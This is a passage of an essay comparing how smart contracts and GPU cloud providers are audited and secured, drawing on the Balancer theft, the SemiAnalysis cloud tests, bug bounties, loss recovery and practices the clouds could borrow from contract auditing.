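| | Smart contracts | GPU clouds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Report | Often public, with scope and findings | SOC 2 reports usually restricted to customers |
| What the auditor examines | One fixed version of the code | A company's controls, on a service that keeps changing |
| Who can repeat the check | Anyone with the skill | Tenants can repeat some tests and remote attestation, but not the audit |
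| Reward for finding faults | Often a published bounty | Rare among specialist providers |
| Visibility of a theft | Usually public, often within minutes | Possibly never visible |
| Who bears the loss | Mostly the depositors | Mostly the customer, unless the contract provides otherwise |

Anyone can rehearse an attack on a smart contract, which may be the biggest practical difference in the table. A researcher can copy the blockchain onto their own computer and attack the copy without harming anyone. At a GPU cloud, there is usually only the live service to test, and a successful attack may expose another customer's data, such as a bank's, to the tester. SemiAnalysis avoided this problem by asking one provider for a second account and attacking that.

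Rewards for reporting security flaws also differ. Together is the only neocloud that Nanos and colleagues know of with a paid bounty program. The others publish a contact address at most. Among the large clouds, Azure and Google pay six figures for the most serious flaws. AWS and Oracle publish rules for reporting, including what researchers may do without legal risk, but Nanos and colleagues complain that the two companies "cheap out" on payment.

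A bounty works only if researchers trust the company to pay. According to Nanos and colleagues, a researcher found a way to run code on other people's systems, but AMD retroactively changed its rules to exclude that kind of attack and refused to pay the researcher $10,000. AMD also asked the researcher to keep the flaw secret for 124 days, when 90 is standard. People who find other flaws in AMD's software may decide not to report them.

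### How quickly anyone notices

The attacks on Balancer began at about 7:45 UTC. Certora, which didn't run the exchange, noticed them from the public record half an hour later and found the cause within three hours of the start. By contrast, the intruders at Hugging Face extracted data for most of a weekend before anyone stopped them, and only Hugging Face employees could see it happening.

Stealing money from a smart contract reduces its balance, whereas copying model weights leaves the originals in place. Holding $100 million for three years without a loss is therefore some evidence that a contract is secure, but a GPU cloud that has reported no thefts over the same period may have missed them.

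The Balancer loss shows that the inference can fail for smart contracts too, because the faulty pools had held users' money for years before anyone stole from them.

### Who bears the loss

AMBCrypto reports that Balancer and its helpers "protected or recovered" $45.7 million and that the attackers still controlled $75.4 million, which is the $121.1 million stolen minus the $45.7 million. But the $45.7 million includes $19.3 million in pools that Balancer paused before anyone could empty them. If that $19.3 million was never part of the amount stolen, the attackers still controlled about $95 million.

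Most of the recovered money was in tokens issued by StakeWise, another project. StakeWise used its control over them to retrieve about $20 million. Other rescuers took money out of vulnerable pools before the attackers reached it. Balancer had already adopted an agreement that gave such rescuers legal protection and 10% of what they saved, up to $1 million per operation.

Xeonus and 0xDanko, in *[BIP-892] Distribution of Rescued Funds from Balancer v2 November 3rd 2025 Attacks*, proposed how to return about $8 million of the rescued money. Money rescued from each pool would go only to that pool's depositors, so depositors in pools where nothing was rescued would get nothing. To claim their share, depositors would have to release Balancer from liability for the theft. Some objected on the forum that they shouldn't have to apply for their own money.

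The developers did face some consequences. In March 2026, Balancer's co-founder Martinelli announced in *On the Future of Balancer* that he was closing Balancer Labs, the company that created the exchange. He cited the legal exposure from the theft and a lack of revenue.

A GPU cloud's customer depends on its contract for compensation. A company the size of OpenAI can negotiate the terms, but for a start-up on standard terms, the provider's liability may be capped at a few months' rent. Recovering stolen model weights, as StakeWise recovered its tokens, would not undo the theft, because other copies could remain.

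### Practices that GPU clouds could adopt

The easiest practice for GPU clouds to copy is publishing a list of audits. Balancer's page gives the scope, firm and date of each audit, with a link to the report. Balancer also shows which contract versions are still supported and warns that some contracts changed after the audit. A GPU cloud could publish a similar table for its host software, network cards and control plane without revealing the findings. A customer could then see, for example, whether anyone had reviewed the storage system since the provider replaced it.

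The table should include what each reviewer left out. Trail of Bits' 2022 report stated that the mathematical library was out of scope, so a careful reader could have noticed the gap three years before the theft. A SOC 2 report names the subcontractors that its auditor didn't examine, but only people allowed to read the report can see that list.

Providers could also write down rules and test them after every change. One rule might be that no tenant's key can retrieve another tenant's records. A program could create pairs of test tenants and send thousands of varied requests from one to look for the other's data. Such a test would probably have caught the monitoring key that let SemiAnalysis read every customer's logs.

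Trail of Bits also recommends mutation testing, in which developers deliberately introduce faults to see whether their tests detect them. A GPU cloud could do this on a spare cluster by reopening the default network partition or turning off the rules that block traffic between tenants. If no alarm goes off, the provider has found a gap in its monitoring that a passed audit wouldn't have revealed.

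Bounties would also work for GPU clouds, with some changes. A provider could put a secret file in one test account, give researchers a second account on the same kind of hardware, and pay $250,000 to the first person who reads the file from the second account. Researchers would need written permission and would have to stop as soon as they saw a real customer's data. An unclaimed prize would be stronger evidence if the provider also published how many people had tried.

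### What doesn't transfer

A commit hash identifies everything that determines how a simple contract behaves, but no hash does this for a GPU cloud. Remote attestation covers some of the cloud's firmware and software, but the service also depends on the technicians who replace parts, the engineers who can change network settings, and the locks on the building. An auditor who sees all of these working one day has only indirect evidence about whether they work the next.

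GPU cloud providers also have more reason than contract developers to keep audit reports private. A contract's code is already public, so an attacker learns relatively little from a published audit that they couldn't work out from the code. They would learn more from a report on a GPU cloud, and the provider may need weeks to install new firmware on thousands of servers. Publishing the findings after the repairs, as SemiAnalysis did, would address much of this concern.

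A GPU cloud's software also shouldn't be immutable, because it needs frequent patches. Some of the providers that SemiAnalysis tested were vulnerable because they hadn't updated their software for years. For a GPU cloud, the nearest equivalent of an immutable smart contract is a public record of every change, such as the log that Apple keeps for Private Cloud Compute.

### Where contract auditing is the weaker model

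Smart-contract audits have largely ignored the people around the code. A SOC 2 auditor would have asked who at Safe could change the website and whether anyone reviewed the changes, which a contract audit wouldn't have covered. The answers might not have stopped the theft.

A SOC 2 Type II report also covers several months of operation, while a contract audit covers one version of the code, which may be out of date the next day. Balancer's developers added one of the new pool types while OpenZeppelin was still reviewing the old ones. A SOC 2 auditor is supposed to test a company's procedure for reviewing changes, but that test doesn't show whether the reviewers understood the arithmetic.

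Contract auditors don't need a license, and no system of peer review checks their work. Brener and colleagues say that OpenZeppelin has explored creating an organization to accredit auditors and set standards of quality and ethics. Licensing doesn't guarantee honest work, as the allegations about Delve suggest, but an accountant who signs a report on tests that nobody did can lose their license. A contract auditor who did the same would mainly risk a bad reputation and perhaps a lawsuit.
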